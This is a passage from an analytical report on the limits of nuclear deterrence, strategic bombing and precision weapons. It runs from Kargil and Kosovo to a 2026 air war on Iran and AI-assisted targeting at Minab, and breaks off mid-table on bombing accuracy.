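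Gerchicoff (2013), in *Restraining Kargil*, considers nuclear deterrence the best explanation for India's restraint. Bailo and Goldsmith show how uncertain this explanation is. The political scientist Šumit Ganguly also credits Pakistan's arsenal, whereas Paul Kapur cites the Indian army chief's recollection that political leaders wanted international support. In 1965, Pakistan had also sent infiltrators into Kashmir, and India responded by attacking across the international border towards Lahore. Neither country had nuclear weapons then, so Pakistan evidently did not need them to try such an operation, but they may have made India's response milder at Kargil.

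India went further in May 2025. After gunmen killed 26 civilians in Indian-held Kashmir in April, India blamed Pakistan and struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir with missiles. Four days of air combat, drone attacks and strikes on air bases followed before a ceasefire. India hit targets in Punjab, Pakistan's heartland, for the first time since 1971, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that India would not give in to nuclear blackmail. Neither army invaded. Pakistan's nuclear arsenal may once have kept Indian forces on their side of the Line of Control, but it now leaves them much more room to attack, partly because missiles and drones allow India to punish Pakistan without sending troops.

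Russia's war in Ukraine tests the paradox less directly, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons. The nuclear rivals, Russia and NATO, have avoided fighting each other. NATO countries supplied Ukraine with weapons but refused to send combat troops, and Russia did not bomb the supply depots in Poland. Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century*, mentions a 257-page index of Russian nuclear statements and foreign responses up to June 2023. Some commentators believe these threats kept the West from helping Ukraine win. Chyba (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review*, calls the invasion a failure of deterrence, but considers it a success for the West that Russia has neither conquered Ukraine nor used nuclear weapons.

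Russia's arsenal of about 5,500 warheads did not prevent attacks on its own territory either. On 6 August 2024 Ukrainian troops entered Russia's Kursk region and soon held about 1,000 square kilometres, in the largest foreign ground attack on Russia since the Second World War. Russia took until the following spring to push almost all of them out, using its own infantry and thousands of North Korean soldiers. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed nuclear-capable Russian bombers. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* points out that Russian doctrine had allowed for a nuclear response to such an attack.

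Neither attack threatened the survival of the Russian state, and Russia might have lost the support of China and India if it had launched a nuclear strike. Russia's thousands of nuclear weapons may have kept NATO out of the war, but Russia still had to use infantry to retake its own villages.

### What the statistics show

*Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus 2009) tested how nuclear weapons affect conflict between pairs of states. When both states had them, the odds of war fell steeply, but the states took more risks in smaller disputes, as the stability-instability paradox predicts. When only one had them, disputes and wars became more likely.

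In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller reanalysed the data. The earlier result implied that nuclear pairs were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war, which Bell and Miller (2013) attribute to a computational error. Estimates that large often appear when a group contains no wars at all, because the statistical model then has nothing to limit the effect. Using more suitable methods, Bell and Miller found that nuclear pairs were not significantly less likely to fight wars. These pairs were also no more prone to minor conflict once the analysis accounted for how much they had fought before getting nuclear weapons.

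A finding of "not significantly less likely" does not rule out an effect. In Bailo and Goldsmith's data for 1954 to 2010, only 44 pairs of states both had nuclear weapons, and 25 of these, such as Britain and France, had no conflicts. Most of the 13,813 non-nuclear pairs in the comparison group had no reason to fight either. Bailo and Goldsmith therefore studied three hostile pairs: India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States. They compared each with a synthetic pair, a weighted mix of other pairs whose record resembled the real pair's before both states had the bomb. After both had it, only one of the three real pairs had as much additional conflict as the paradox predicts.

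Bell and Miller found that minor conflict was more common between nuclear and non-nuclear states, and suggested that nuclear states start disputes in new places. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden* (2023) reports that this result is not robust, but that other states are less likely to start military disputes with nuclear-armed ones. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear weapons as shields*, also found that opponents of nuclear states hold back from violence in crises, though crises are about as common.

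These studies may have missed small wars that rivals fought through others. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, added a measure of this indirect conflict and found it significantly more likely when both states have nuclear weapons. If the finding holds, nuclear weapons shifted some of the rivalry into other countries' wars, many of them irregular.

### Nuclear threats as coercion

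States that cannot use nuclear weapons to control territory might still use them to extract concessions. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann tested this in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book on nuclear coercion. They examined 210 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which a state threatened force unless another changed its behaviour or gave something up. They counted a threat as successful if the target met every demand and the threatening state did not have to use force.

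States with nuclear weapons succeeded in coercing their targets 20 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for states without them. Nuclear states facing a non-nuclear target succeeded only 16 per cent of the time. The difference between nuclear and non-nuclear states was no longer statistically significant after controlling for the stakes, conventional strength and other factors, but there was no evidence that nuclear weapons helped. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons cannot seize a disputed town or free a hostage, and that few disputes matter enough to the challenger to make a nuclear attack believable. Argentina, for instance, refused to leave the Falkland Islands in 1982, and Britain had to send a fleet and troops to retake them.

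In about a third of the failed threats on their list, a nuclear state demanded that a government stop supporting or sheltering rebels or terrorists. Apartheid South Africa made six such threats to its neighbours in the 1980s. In 1964 the United States demanded that North Vietnam stop helping the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South. In 1998 and 2001 it demanded that the Taliban hand over al-Qaeda's leaders.

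Kroenig (2013) objected that the dataset produces implausible results, such as militarily weaker states making more successful threats. Using different data, he found that the state with more nuclear weapons tends to win a crisis. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013), in *Survivability not Superiority*, replied that his finding depends heavily on how one codes the cases.

In Good Authority's *Why nuclear superiority matters for compellence* (2014), Kroenig, Miriam Krieger and Hans Noel used Sechser's data to show that nuclear states made a threat about once in every 1,000 opportunities, and other states once in 16,000. Nuclear states therefore won a concession about once in every 5,000 opportunities, compared with once in 69,000 for other states, although each threat was no more likely to succeed. But the nuclear states include the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, whose fleets and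 distant interests would have given them more occasions to threaten other countries even without the bomb.

Most of these threats had nothing to do with nuclear weapons, which is a problem for both sides. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) found only ten threats since 1945 that were actually nuclear, of which about 30 per cent succeeded. The plausible successes are Japan in 1945, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the second Soviet threat to China in 1969. They argue that success rates are hard to interpret because a government that expects to lose usually gives way before anyone makes a nuclear threat, so the governments that do face one are unusually determined. Ten cases are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that nuclear coercion occasionally works when the stakes are extreme.

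### Nuclear weapons against guerrillas

In the spring of 1966 the physicist Freeman Dyson heard a senior Pentagon official suggest using a nuclear weapon in Vietnam from time to time, to keep the other side guessing. The Los Angeles Times' *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today* reports that Dyson and three other members of JASON, a group of scientists who advised the Pentagon, were appalled and decided to study the idea.

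Dyson, Gomer and colleagues (1967), in *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, examined what the United States would gain by using nuclear weapons on military targets in the war zone while avoiding civilian deaths where possible. They assumed at first that the enemy could not respond with nuclear weapons. Bridges, airfields and missile sites were good targets, but small groups of soldiers moving under trees were harder to find than to destroy. In one American exercise, a reconnaissance plane flew eight missions over infantry, tanks and trucks without locating any, and a slower plane found 31 per cent of its targets.

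The scientists also considered blocking the enemy's supply routes. Several hundred large weapons could knock down enough forest to close the trails, but they roughly estimated that 50,000 people could reopen many of the trails in a month or two, and noted that "a tree can only be blown down once". Using radioactive fallout to stop people from walking across a 100-mile front would take explosions with a total fission yield of 130 megatons a year, and the fallout would threaten the lives of people living up to 200 miles away.

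They then estimated how many nuclear weapons it would take to replace Rolling Thunder, the American bombing campaign against North Vietnam. An earlier study had found that one nuclear weapon was equivalent to about 12 conventional sorties, so replacing one year's roughly 28,000 attack sorties would take about 2,400 weapons. Because the bombing had paused for part of that year, they raised the estimate to 3,000 a year. Even then, porters and bicycles would have kept some supplies moving.

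War games had made nuclear weapons look far more effective. In one, 208 of them killed 140,000 communist troops in 30 days, but only because the players had moved an army of 310,000 through mountain passes in a few days. Dyson and colleagues expected that in a longer game the enemy would return to the forest, each strike would achieve less, and the fighting would end in stalemate. They also pointed out that American forces were crowded into 14 bases, so guerrillas with about 100 small nuclear weapons from the Soviet Union or China could essentially destroy American fighting power in Vietnam. They concluded that using nuclear weapons would bring no decisive advantage even if the enemy could not retaliate, and would do serious harm if he could.

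The study took only three months of work in total, and its authors called most of their conclusions tentative. They disliked the idea from the start, but their reasoning is easy to check and most of it is sound. They did not consider destroying North Vietnam's cities, which might have ended the country's ability to wage war but would have killed a large part of its population.

France and the Soviet Union also fought insurgents as nuclear powers. France tested its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara in February 1960, while more than 400,000 of its troops were fighting Algeria's independence movement. It gave up Algeria two years later. Algeria is weak evidence, however, because France had no nuclear force ready for use until 1964. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons when it invaded Afghanistan in 1979. It kept about 100,000 soldiers there, lost some 15,000 over nine years,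 and withdrew in 1989 without defeating the rebels, whom the United States armed through Pakistan.

### Taboo or lack of usefulness?

Nuclear weapons might have failed to stop guerrilla war only because their owners refused to use them. Nina Tannenwald, a political scientist at Brown University, argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that a belief that using nuclear weapons is wrong took hold after 1945 and restrained American leaders even when they faced no risk of retaliation. The alternative explanation is that the weapons were of little use against scattered fighters.

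For most of the Vietnam War, lack of military usefulness and a moral taboo both predict that the United States would not use nuclear weapons, but the siege of Khe Sanh in early 1968 helps separate the two explanations. Tens of thousands of North Vietnamese soldiers had gathered around an American base in a thinly populated area, a rare target of the kind that Dyson and colleagues thought suitable. General William Westmoreland began planning to have nuclear weapons at hand, and President Johnson ordered him to stop. Lack of usefulness does not fully explain that order. A moral taboo may have contributed, but Johnson also feared a wider war with China, and conventional bombing helped to hold the base.

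The American public seems less opposed to using nuclear weapons than a strict taboo would require. In 2013 Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published an experiment in which Americans chose how to attack a terrorist group's nuclear laboratory. About a fifth preferred a nuclear strike when it was as likely to succeed as a conventional one, and about half did when it was twice as likely.

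Leaders probably refrained from using nuclear weapons against dispersed guerrillas more because the weapons would have achieved little than because of the taboo. The taboo and the fear of escalation matter more in the few cases where insurgents concentrated, or where a government could have threatened the cities of a state that supported them. Removing the taboo would therefore have made irregular war much worse for civilians without helping armies find the fighters.

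### The absence of total war

The best evidence that nuclear weapons displaced any kind of war is that no two great powers have fought a total war since 1945, even though the United States and the Soviet Union were hostile for over forty years and had crises over Berlin and Cuba. The longest earlier peace among the great powers of modern Europe lasted 43 years, from 1871 to 1914. Robert Art and Kenneth Waltz, whom Mueller quotes in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons*, attributed the low risk of war in Europe to military planning on both sides and the fear of nuclear escalation.

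Mueller argued in 1988 that the peace would probably have lasted without nuclear weapons. He reasoned that the Second World War had shown how destructive another such war would be, that both superpowers were fairly content with what they had gained from the last one, and that Soviet leaders preferred supporting revolutions to invading western Europe. The length of the peace cannot settle whether he was right. In the 150 years before 1945 there were three wars on the scale of the Napoleonic Wars or the world wars, or about one every 50 years. If such wars broke out at random at that rate, there would still be about a one-in-five chance of going 80 years without one.

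Memories of the First World War didn't prevent the Second, which began 21 years later. Hitler could hope to win quickly with acceptable losses, as he did against France. No leader could reasonably hope for that against an opponent whose missiles would survive a first strike and destroy his cities within hours. In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev both made concessions, and their letters show that they feared nuclear war. The bomb probably made total war between nuclear powers considerably less likely, even if other causes would have kept the peace some of the time.

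The effect also depends on both sides having forces that can survive a first strike. In RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), Albert Wohlstetter warned that deterrence was not automatic and would be harder to achieve in the 1960s than people assumed. Submarines and protected missile silos later made retaliation much more certain. A technology that could reliably find and destroy them, as some people expect of advanced AI, would make retaliation less certain again.

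The nuclear powers of the Cold War kept their armies, although Nobel had predicted that nations able to annihilate each other would disband their troops. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* notes that NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, each spent enormous sums every year preparing for a conventional attack by the other. In the late 1980s each alliance still had more than two million military personnel in Europe.

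## Can air power win wars without ground forces?

Nuclear strategists inherited the theory that bombers could defeat a country by attacking its cities and factories while its army was still in the field. The theory spread after the First World War, when officers wanted to avoid another stalemate in the trenches. ACOUP's *Collections* (2022), an essay on a military history blog, traces much of modern warfare to that wish. Arthur Harris, who commanded Britain's bombers from 1942, still felt that wish strongly. *The Age of the World Wars, 1914–1945* quotes his remark about "the morons volunteering to get hung up in the wire" in Flanders.

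### Douhet, Mitchell and Trenchard

In *The Command of the Air* (1921), the Italian general Giulio Douhet set out the theory that aircraft would decide wars instead of armies. An invader on the ground has to get past the defending army, but aircraft can fly over it and arrive from any direction. Douhet thought no defender could guard so much sky, so each side's best protection was to destroy the other's aircraft first, preferably on the ground. The winner could then bomb the enemy's "vital centers", which Hindustan Times' *U.S. and Israeli Military Campaign Tests Limits of Air Power* lists as industry, transport, communications, government and the will of the people. Douhet recommended using explosives, fire bombs and poison gas, and expected terrified civilians to demand peace, perhaps before the armies had finished mobilising. Armies would still have to hold the frontier in the meantime.

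Billy Mitchell, who had commanded American air units in France, put more emphasis on bombing factories and transport than on terror. In July 1921 his bombers sank a captured German battleship off Virginia, though the ship was at anchor and had no crew to defend it. Hugh Trenchard, who led Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) through the 1920s, claimed with little evidence that bombing did twenty times as much damage to morale as to property. German air raids had killed about 1,400 people in Britain during the First World War and had sometimes stopped work in factories, but nobody had yet tried a long campaign against cities.

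All three men also wanted air forces to be independent of armies and navies, and a service that could win a war by itself had a good claim to its own budget.

### Air control in Iraq

Trenchard first got the chance to replace soldiers with aircraft in the colonies. Britain took over Iraq after the First World War and faced a large revolt in 1920. Suppressing it required reinforcements from India and cost about £40 million. Trenchard offered to police the country from the air for much less. Winston Churchill, the colonial secretary, accepted, and in October 1922 the RAF took command of all British forces in Iraq, with eight squadrons.

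The method, called air control, was a form of coercion. When a tribe refused to pay taxes or hand over a wanted man, an official sent an ultimatum and aircraft dropped leaflets warning people to leave. If the tribe still refused, the RAF bombed its houses, animals and crops until it gave in. Military spending in Iraq fell steeply, and by the end of the decade the last regular British and Indian infantry battalions had left.

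The RAF still needed soldiers in Iraq, but fewer of them were British. It relied on armoured cars, several thousand locally recruited troops called the Levies, a new Iraqi army, and intelligence officers who lived among the tribes. Its most persistent opponent was Sheikh Mahmud, a Kurdish leader in the northern town of Sulaymaniyah. Bombing did not remove him, and when ground columns drove him out in 1923, he came back after they left. Iraqi troops had to occupy the town in 1924, and he surrendered in 1931. In Palestine, where the RAF was also in charge, riots broke out in 1929 in towns where aircraft could not bomb one group without hitting another, and Britain had to bring in infantry.

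Air control therefore replaced British garrisons to a considerable extent, but only with help from a local government and its troops. New Statesman (2017) reports the historian Thomas Hippler's view that using aircraft to make rebellious tribes submit became the model for the much larger bombing campaigns of the Second World War.

### Germany and Japan

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, set up in November 1944, had a staff of more than 1,000 who inspected bombed factories, read captured records and interviewed officials and civilians. It concluded that air power had been decisive in western Europe, but its detailed findings do not support Douhet's theory.

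British and American aircraft dropped about 2.7 million tons of bombs in the European war. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that bombing killed at least 305,000 German civilians and destroyed or badly damaged about a fifth of the country's homes. Morale fell, but people kept working, partly because they had to earn a living and partly because the Nazi police state gave them little choice. German weapons output roughly tripled between early 1942 and mid-1944, even as the raids grew.

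Bombing did much more damage once the Allies concentrated on oil and railways. Germany made most of its aviation fuel from coal, in a small number of large plants. American bombers began attacking these plants in May 1944, and the plants' monthly output fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 tons in September. German pilots could barely train, and tanks ran short of fuel. Attacks on railways then kept coal from reaching factories and power stations. But by then Allied armies were advancing on Germany from both sides, and the Soviet army had captured Romania's oil fields. The bombing helped those armies win, and Germany surrendered only after they had overrun most of the country.

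Japan is better evidence for the theory, since it surrendered before any invasion of its main islands. Bombers burned about 40 per cent of the built-up area of 66 cities, and the Survey estimated that air attacks killed about 330,000 people, including those at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In the Survey's opinion, Japan would have surrendered by the end of 1945 even without the atomic bombs, the Soviet attack or a planned invasion. Critics have pointed out that several Japanese leaders contradicted this in their interviews with the Survey.

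The Survey also found that submarines and mines had cut off so many of Japan's imports that bombers were often destroying factories that had already run out of raw materials. The bombers flew mostly from the Mariana Islands, which American troops had captured in the summer of 1944. About 5,000 of those troops died in the fighting. Japan therefore surrendered without an invasion of its main islands, but air power alone did not force it to surrender.

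### Punishment and denial

The political scientist Robert Pape (1996), in *Bombing to Win*, explains such results by distinguishing two ways to coerce a government that can still fight. Punishment means harming its people, for example by bombing cities. Denial means convincing the government that its military strategy will not gain or keep the territory it is fighting over. Pape tested the distinction on 33 air campaigns and studied five wars in detail. He concluded that, with conventional weapons, denial sometimes works and punishment rarely does.

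Pape argues that conventional bombs do limited harm compared with what a modern country can endure, and that governments often accept heavy civilian losses when important territory is at stake. Once they no longer expect to win, however, losses that seemed bearable become pointless. He thinks Japan surrendered mainly because its leaders lost confidence that they could defeat an invasion. He makes an exception for nuclear weapons, which can do so much harm that threatening civilians with them would work if the target believed the threat.

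The Vietnam War allows a comparison of bombing campaigns by the same attacker against the same country. In Operation Rolling Thunder, from March 1965 to the end of October 1968, the United States tried to make North Vietnam stop supporting the communist forces in the South. President Johnson increased the bombing gradually, hoping that the North would give in to save its small industrial base, but it did not. President Nixon's Linebacker campaigns, from May to October 1972 and for eleven days that December, preceded a peace agreement in January 1973.

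Pape rules out several explanations for the difference. North Vietnam was equally determined in both periods, while American determination had declined. Neither side's interests in the South had changed much. The North's civilians were less vulnerable by 1972, and the list of military targets was nearly the same. But the North had changed how it fought. Until 1968 its allies in the South fought mainly as guerrillas, and by one American estimate from 1967 they needed only about 34 tons of supplies a day from outside, which a few trucks could carry. In March 1972 the North invaded with more than 100,000 soldiers and hundreds of tanks. This force could not advance without large deliveries of fuel and ammunition, so bombing could now defeat the North's strategy.

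Pape's comparison of the Johnson and Nixon bombing campaigns is useful, but the two differed in more ways than he suggests. By 1972 American aircraft had laser-guided bombs, which destroyed bridges that had survived years of attacks. Nixon also demanded less than Johnson had, since he was willing to let northern troops stay in the South, and he was improving relations with the North's main suppliers, China and the Soviet Union. The South Vietnamese army did most of the ground fighting that stopped the invasion. When the North invaded again in 1975 and American aircraft did not intervene, that army collapsed within two months.

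War on the Rocks describes critics who found Pape's categories too mechanical. An article from Air University, the US Air Force's centre for military education, accuses him of bias against strategic bombers, but also attributes the decisive victories in these wars to air, land and sea forces working together. Pape admits that denial is hard to separate from simply winning the war, because both confront the enemy with military failure. This matters for air power because a government usually loses confidence in its strategy when its army is in trouble, and causing that trouble often requires another army.

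### Fifty-three attempts

In *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?* (2001), Horowitz and Reiter examined every attempt they could find to coerce a country with air power between 1917 and 1999. They counted an attempt as a success if the target did what the attacker demanded, either before any bombing or shortly after it began. According to The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013), 19 of the 53 attempts succeeded, or 36 per cent. Sechser and Fuhrmann found a similar rate, 32 per cent, for threats by states without nuclear weapons, although the two studies define success differently.

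Horowitz and Reiter then used a statistical model to estimate how various conditions change the chance of success. Coercion worked more often when the target's military was more vulnerable, but the vulnerability of its civilians made no difference, which supports Pape. Whether the target was a democracy or a dictatorship did not matter either. Attempts were less likely to succeed when the attacker demanded a change of leadership, presumably because the leaders who had to agree would lose power.

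Fifty-three cases are few for a model with several variables, and they provide little evidence about air power alone because many of the targets were also fighting an army or facing a blockade.

### Why Milosevic gave up Kosovo

Kosovo is the hardest case for people who doubt that air power can win by itself. On 24 March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to make its president, Slobodan Milosevic, withdraw the forces attacking ethnic Albanians in the province. Many NATO leaders expected him to give in within days, but his forces drove about 850,000 people out of Kosovo before he accepted NATO's main demands on 3 June. The bombing stopped a week later, after 78 days. No NATO soldier had died in combat. The British historian John Keegan, who had doubted that bombing would work, wrote that the surrender proved air power alone could win a war.

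Milosevic's army suffered too little damage to explain why he yielded. NATO claimed during the war to have hit about 120 tanks, but American investigators in Kosovo afterwards found only 14 destroyed ones. Bombing did much more harm to bridges, power stations, oil refineries and factories, some of which belonged to Milosevic's associates. In a 2001 study for RAND, Stephen Hosmer argued that Milosevic expected NATO to destroy the rest of the country's infrastructure if he refused its final terms. If Hosmer is right, Kosovo is a rare case in which punishment worked, contrary to Pape's theory.

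Other explanations give more weight to ground forces. Hindustan Times notes that NATO benefited from the Kosovo Liberation Army, an insurgent group that fought Yugoslav troops, and from British warnings of a possible invasion. The insurgents made some Yugoslav units gather where aircraft could find them, but they never came close to taking the province. The political scientist Andrew Stigler argued in 2002 that the threat of invasion could hardly have forced a decision in early June, because NATO governments had not agreed to invade and would have needed months to prepare. But Milosevic could see NATO troops gathering in Albania and Macedonia, and President Clinton had stopped ruling out their use.

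Russia's position also changed. Milosevic had hoped that Moscow would protect him or that NATO would split, but on 2 June Russia's envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, came to Belgrade and presented the terms together with Finland's president. This visit explains the timing of Milosevic's acceptance better than anything on the battlefield. It also made the bombing more frightening, because he no longer had reason to think he could outlast it.

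NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999 was almost certainly necessary to make Slobodan Milosevic accept its terms over Kosovo, since he had rejected similar terms before it. It is much less clear whether the bombing would have been enough without Russia's pressure and the possibility of an invasion. NATO also softened its terms. Its February proposal would have let NATO troops move freely throughout Yugoslavia, while the June agreement confined them to Kosovo and put the province under United Nations administration.

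After the bombing, NATO planned a force of about 50,000 soldiers to protect returning refugees and keep order. Air power had coerced Milosevic into withdrawing from Kosovo, but controlling the territory still took an army. He remained president until October 2000, when mass protests made him accept his defeat in the September election.

### The war on Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Hindustan Times reported in March that, within hours of the first strikes, President Trump had called on Iranians to rise up. He later demanded unconditional surrender and a say in choosing the next leader. Before then, no air campaign had ever replaced a government without troops or a local force on the ground. In Libya in 2011, for instance, NATO aircraft helped rebels fighting Muammar Gaddafi's army.

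The American military described narrower aims. According to Newsmax's *Gen. Caine* (2026), General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, listed three: dismantling Iran's missile and drone forces, destroying its navy and crippling its arms industry. A Pentagon article on Joint Base San Antonio's website adds the goal of ensuring that Iran never has nuclear weapons, and says all the goals were accomplished. But the preliminary peace deal that American and Iranian officials announced in June left Iran's nuclear programme to later talks, as Hafezi, Ehab and Pamuk (2026) reported in *Iran, US agree to halt war and reopen Hormuz, sending oil prices*.

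Sentinel Assam's *US Strikes 1,000+ Iran Targets in Operation Epic Fury* reports Caine's statement that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By the ceasefire of 8 April, after 38 days, they had struck more than 13,000. Caine estimated at that point that they had destroyed 80 per cent of Iran's air defence systems and sunk more than 90 per cent of its navy (Defense One, 2026). Iran had still shot down an American F-15 fighter five days before the ceasefire, and then an A-10 attack aircraft that was helping to rescue the crew.

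### Maven and the school at Minab

American forces chose some of these targets with the help of Maven, a Pentagon system that uses AI to search satellite images and other intelligence for things to attack. Such targeting software combines surveillance data in one database, identifies possible targets, ranks them and assigns a missile or aircraft to each, according to the retired British general Richard Barrons in The National's *Why US military might and Israeli 'magical thinking' have battered*, published in late April. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said in March that AI tools let his staff sift vast amounts of data in seconds, according to Israel National News' *CENTCOM Chief*.

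A thousand targets in a day is about one every 86 seconds, but AI did not have to find them all at that speed. Caine said the opening attack followed months and in some cases years of planning. He also said that American forces immediately attacked more than 4,000 targets that appeared during the campaign, which better indicates what faster targeting adds. Nobody has published an estimate of how many they would have missed without AI.

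On the first day, American strikes hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh school in the southern city of Minab during lessons. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) cites the news site Drop Site, which counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that at least 123 children died. President Trump at first blamed Iran, but a preliminary Pentagon inquiry found the United States responsible.

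According to a Bloomberg report published by The Straits Times in October, Pentagon investigators attributed the Minab strike partly to flawed intelligence, outdated images and too much reliance on AI. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) adds Bloomberg's finding that Maven had recommended the site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said he believed a human had made the final decision. Both statements can be true, because a person can make the final decision by approving a recommendation without checking the images, which leaves the error uncorrected. The Pentagon was still withholding the full report in October, so outsiders could not tell how much the software and its users had each contributed.

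### What the bombing left

Iran's government survived. An 88-member assembly chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba to succeed him. The state still had a regular army of more than 300,000, a militia of about 600,000, and the Revolutionary Guards, a separate force of about 190,000 that exists to protect the regime. In March, experts looked for soldiers deserting or refusing orders, as many had in the 1979 revolution, but saw no sign of it.

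The National reports that by late April Iran had lost 130 of its 145 warships, 36 of about 110 working aircraft and some 60 per cent of its 470 missile launchers. But it still had speedboats, drones and small trading vessels that could lay mines. It had also buried missile factories deep underground. It had let junior officers decide when to fire, so killing senior commanders was less useful.

Estimates of Iran's remaining ballistic missiles vary widely. Hindustan Times' *Iran has up to 2,500 missiles despite US-Israel strikes* and The Jewish Chronicle's *Iran ‘building 50 missiles a month’ in push to replenish arsenal*, both from November, give much higher figures than the American government's public statements suggest.

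| Date in 2026 | Estimated ballistic missiles | Estimate by | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the war | About 2,500 | Israel | The Jewish Chronicle |
| Late April | 700–1,000 | Israeli intelligence | The National |
| November | 1,500–2,500 | US intelligence | Hindustan Times |

These numbers are inconsistent. Iran had launched at least 2,200 ballistic missiles by November. If it started with 2,500 and built 50 a month, it would have had only about 700 left even if bombing had destroyed none. Either the pre-war estimate was too low, Iran built missiles faster than that, or the recent figures are too high. American officials acknowledge their estimate is uncertain, partly because Iran can assemble new missiles from parts it stored before the war.

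Iran's attacks also used up expensive defences. The Jewish Chronicle cites an estimate that the attacks used up at least 1,000 American Patriot interceptors, roughly eighteen months of production, which cost about $4 million each.

Iran's most effective weapon was disrupting shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf through which about a fifth of the world's oil passed before the war. It could do this without defeating the American fleet, by making shipowners and insurers afraid of mines, drones and missiles, much as the Houthis had done in the Red Sea before and after the American strikes on them in 2025. The United States responded in April with a naval blockade of Iran's ports. The June deal briefly ended both the disruption and the blockade, but Iran resumed its attacks on ships in July and the United States resumed the blockade.

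The war was still unresolved in early December. CBS News' *Live Updates* reported on 4 December that Iran refused to reopen the strait until the United States met seven conditions. At least 19 vessels had come under attack in or near the strait between 1 and 27 November. Oil cost over 30 per cent more than before the war, although the US government maintained that the shipping lanes were open and Gulf oil exports had recovered. The naval blockade had turned back 163 ships. The American Conservative's *Iran War Day 282* quotes the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, as saying Iran would have no oil income left by the end of December. If the loss of income makes Iran give in, the blockade, a much older method than bombing, will deserve much of the credit.

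### A military success with the wrong aims?

Some observers think the air campaign itself succeeded. A retired Indian air marshal argues in *In Iran, US and Israeli air power has been successful* (The Indian Express, April) that aircraft did what the military asked of them. They struck tens of thousands of targets at long range and killed Iran's leaders, with aircraft losses he considers acceptable for a war of this size. He blames politicians who expected a popular uprising to follow, kept changing their aims and hesitated to send ground troops. In *The Middle East Power Paradox* (The Washington Institute), Dana Stroul likewise considers the campaign a tactical success that could not make up for strategic mistakes.

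This defence is fair on regime change, because the American military never promised it. But the politicians chose bombing largely because it seemed to offer a political result without an invasion. *Airpower, Ground Warfare, And The Limits Of 'Post-Heroic Warfare'* (Bommakanti, 2026) attributes the choice to low costs for the attacker and Western societies' reluctance to accept casualties. By late April the war had killed 13 American service members, probably far fewer than an invasion of a country of 90 million people would have.

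The defence is weaker when applied to the military's own aims. In March, Cooper said his mission was to "end their ability to project power and harass shipping" in the strait, but Iran was still doing both nine months later. The damage to Iran's fleet and factories may limit what it can do for years, but its missile force recovered faster than officials had claimed was possible.

Earlier research gave reasons to expect this. Horowitz and Reiter had found that demands for new leaders make bombing less likely to succeed. Pape's theory implies that Iran's strategy was hard to defeat from the air because it depended on small, hidden and cheap weapons that needed few supplies, much like the guerrilla war in South Vietnam before 1968. Better targeting can help against such weapons, but the attacker still has to find them before they fire and keep finding their replacements.

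Kelly Grieco, an air power specialist at the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, told Hindustan Times that ground forces make bombing more effective. Air attacks make an enemy scatter its troops, which reduces its ability to attack but also makes the troops harder to hit. An opposing army forces the enemy to gather its troops again or lose ground, and gathered troops are easier to hit from the air. Iran faced no opposing army, so its forces could stay scattered.

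## Did precision weapons make small ground forces enough?

The Gulf War of 1991 persuaded many officers and politicians that a small ground force would be enough if guided weapons did most of the destruction. The United States tried this plan, which is less extreme than relying on bombing alone, in Afghanistan in 2001 and in Iraq in 2003.

### What guidance changes

An unguided bomb's path depends on its speed, its height and the wind, so releasing it half a second late can make it miss by hundreds of feet. A laser-guided bomb steers towards the reflection of a laser that someone keeps pointed at the target. Later bombs steer to a set of coordinates using satellite navigation, which works even through cloud.

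Air forces measure bombing accuracy by the radius of the circle around the aim point in which half the bombs land. This report calls that radius the miss distance. If bombs scatter around the aim point in the usual bell-shaped pattern, the chance that one bomb hits a round target is 1 − ½^((r/m)²), where r is the target's radius and m is the miss distance. When the target is small compared with the miss distance, halving the miss distance makes a hit about four times as likely.

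In *Precision Guided Munitions and the New Era of Warfare*, Hallion estimates how many bombs it took to hit a 60-by-100-foot target with 90 per cent probability. The target has the same area as a circle with a radius of 44 feet, so we can use the formula to check the estimates.

| Miss distance | Chance that one bomb hits | Bombs for a 90% chance (formula) | Bombs (Hallion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,300 feet (Second World War) | 1 in 8,200 | 18,900 | 9,070 |
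| 1,000 feet (Korea) | 1 in 760 | 1,740 | 1,100 |
| 400 feet (Vietnam, unguided) | 1 in 120 | 280 | 176 |
| 20 feet (early laser-guided bombs) | 96% | 1 | – |

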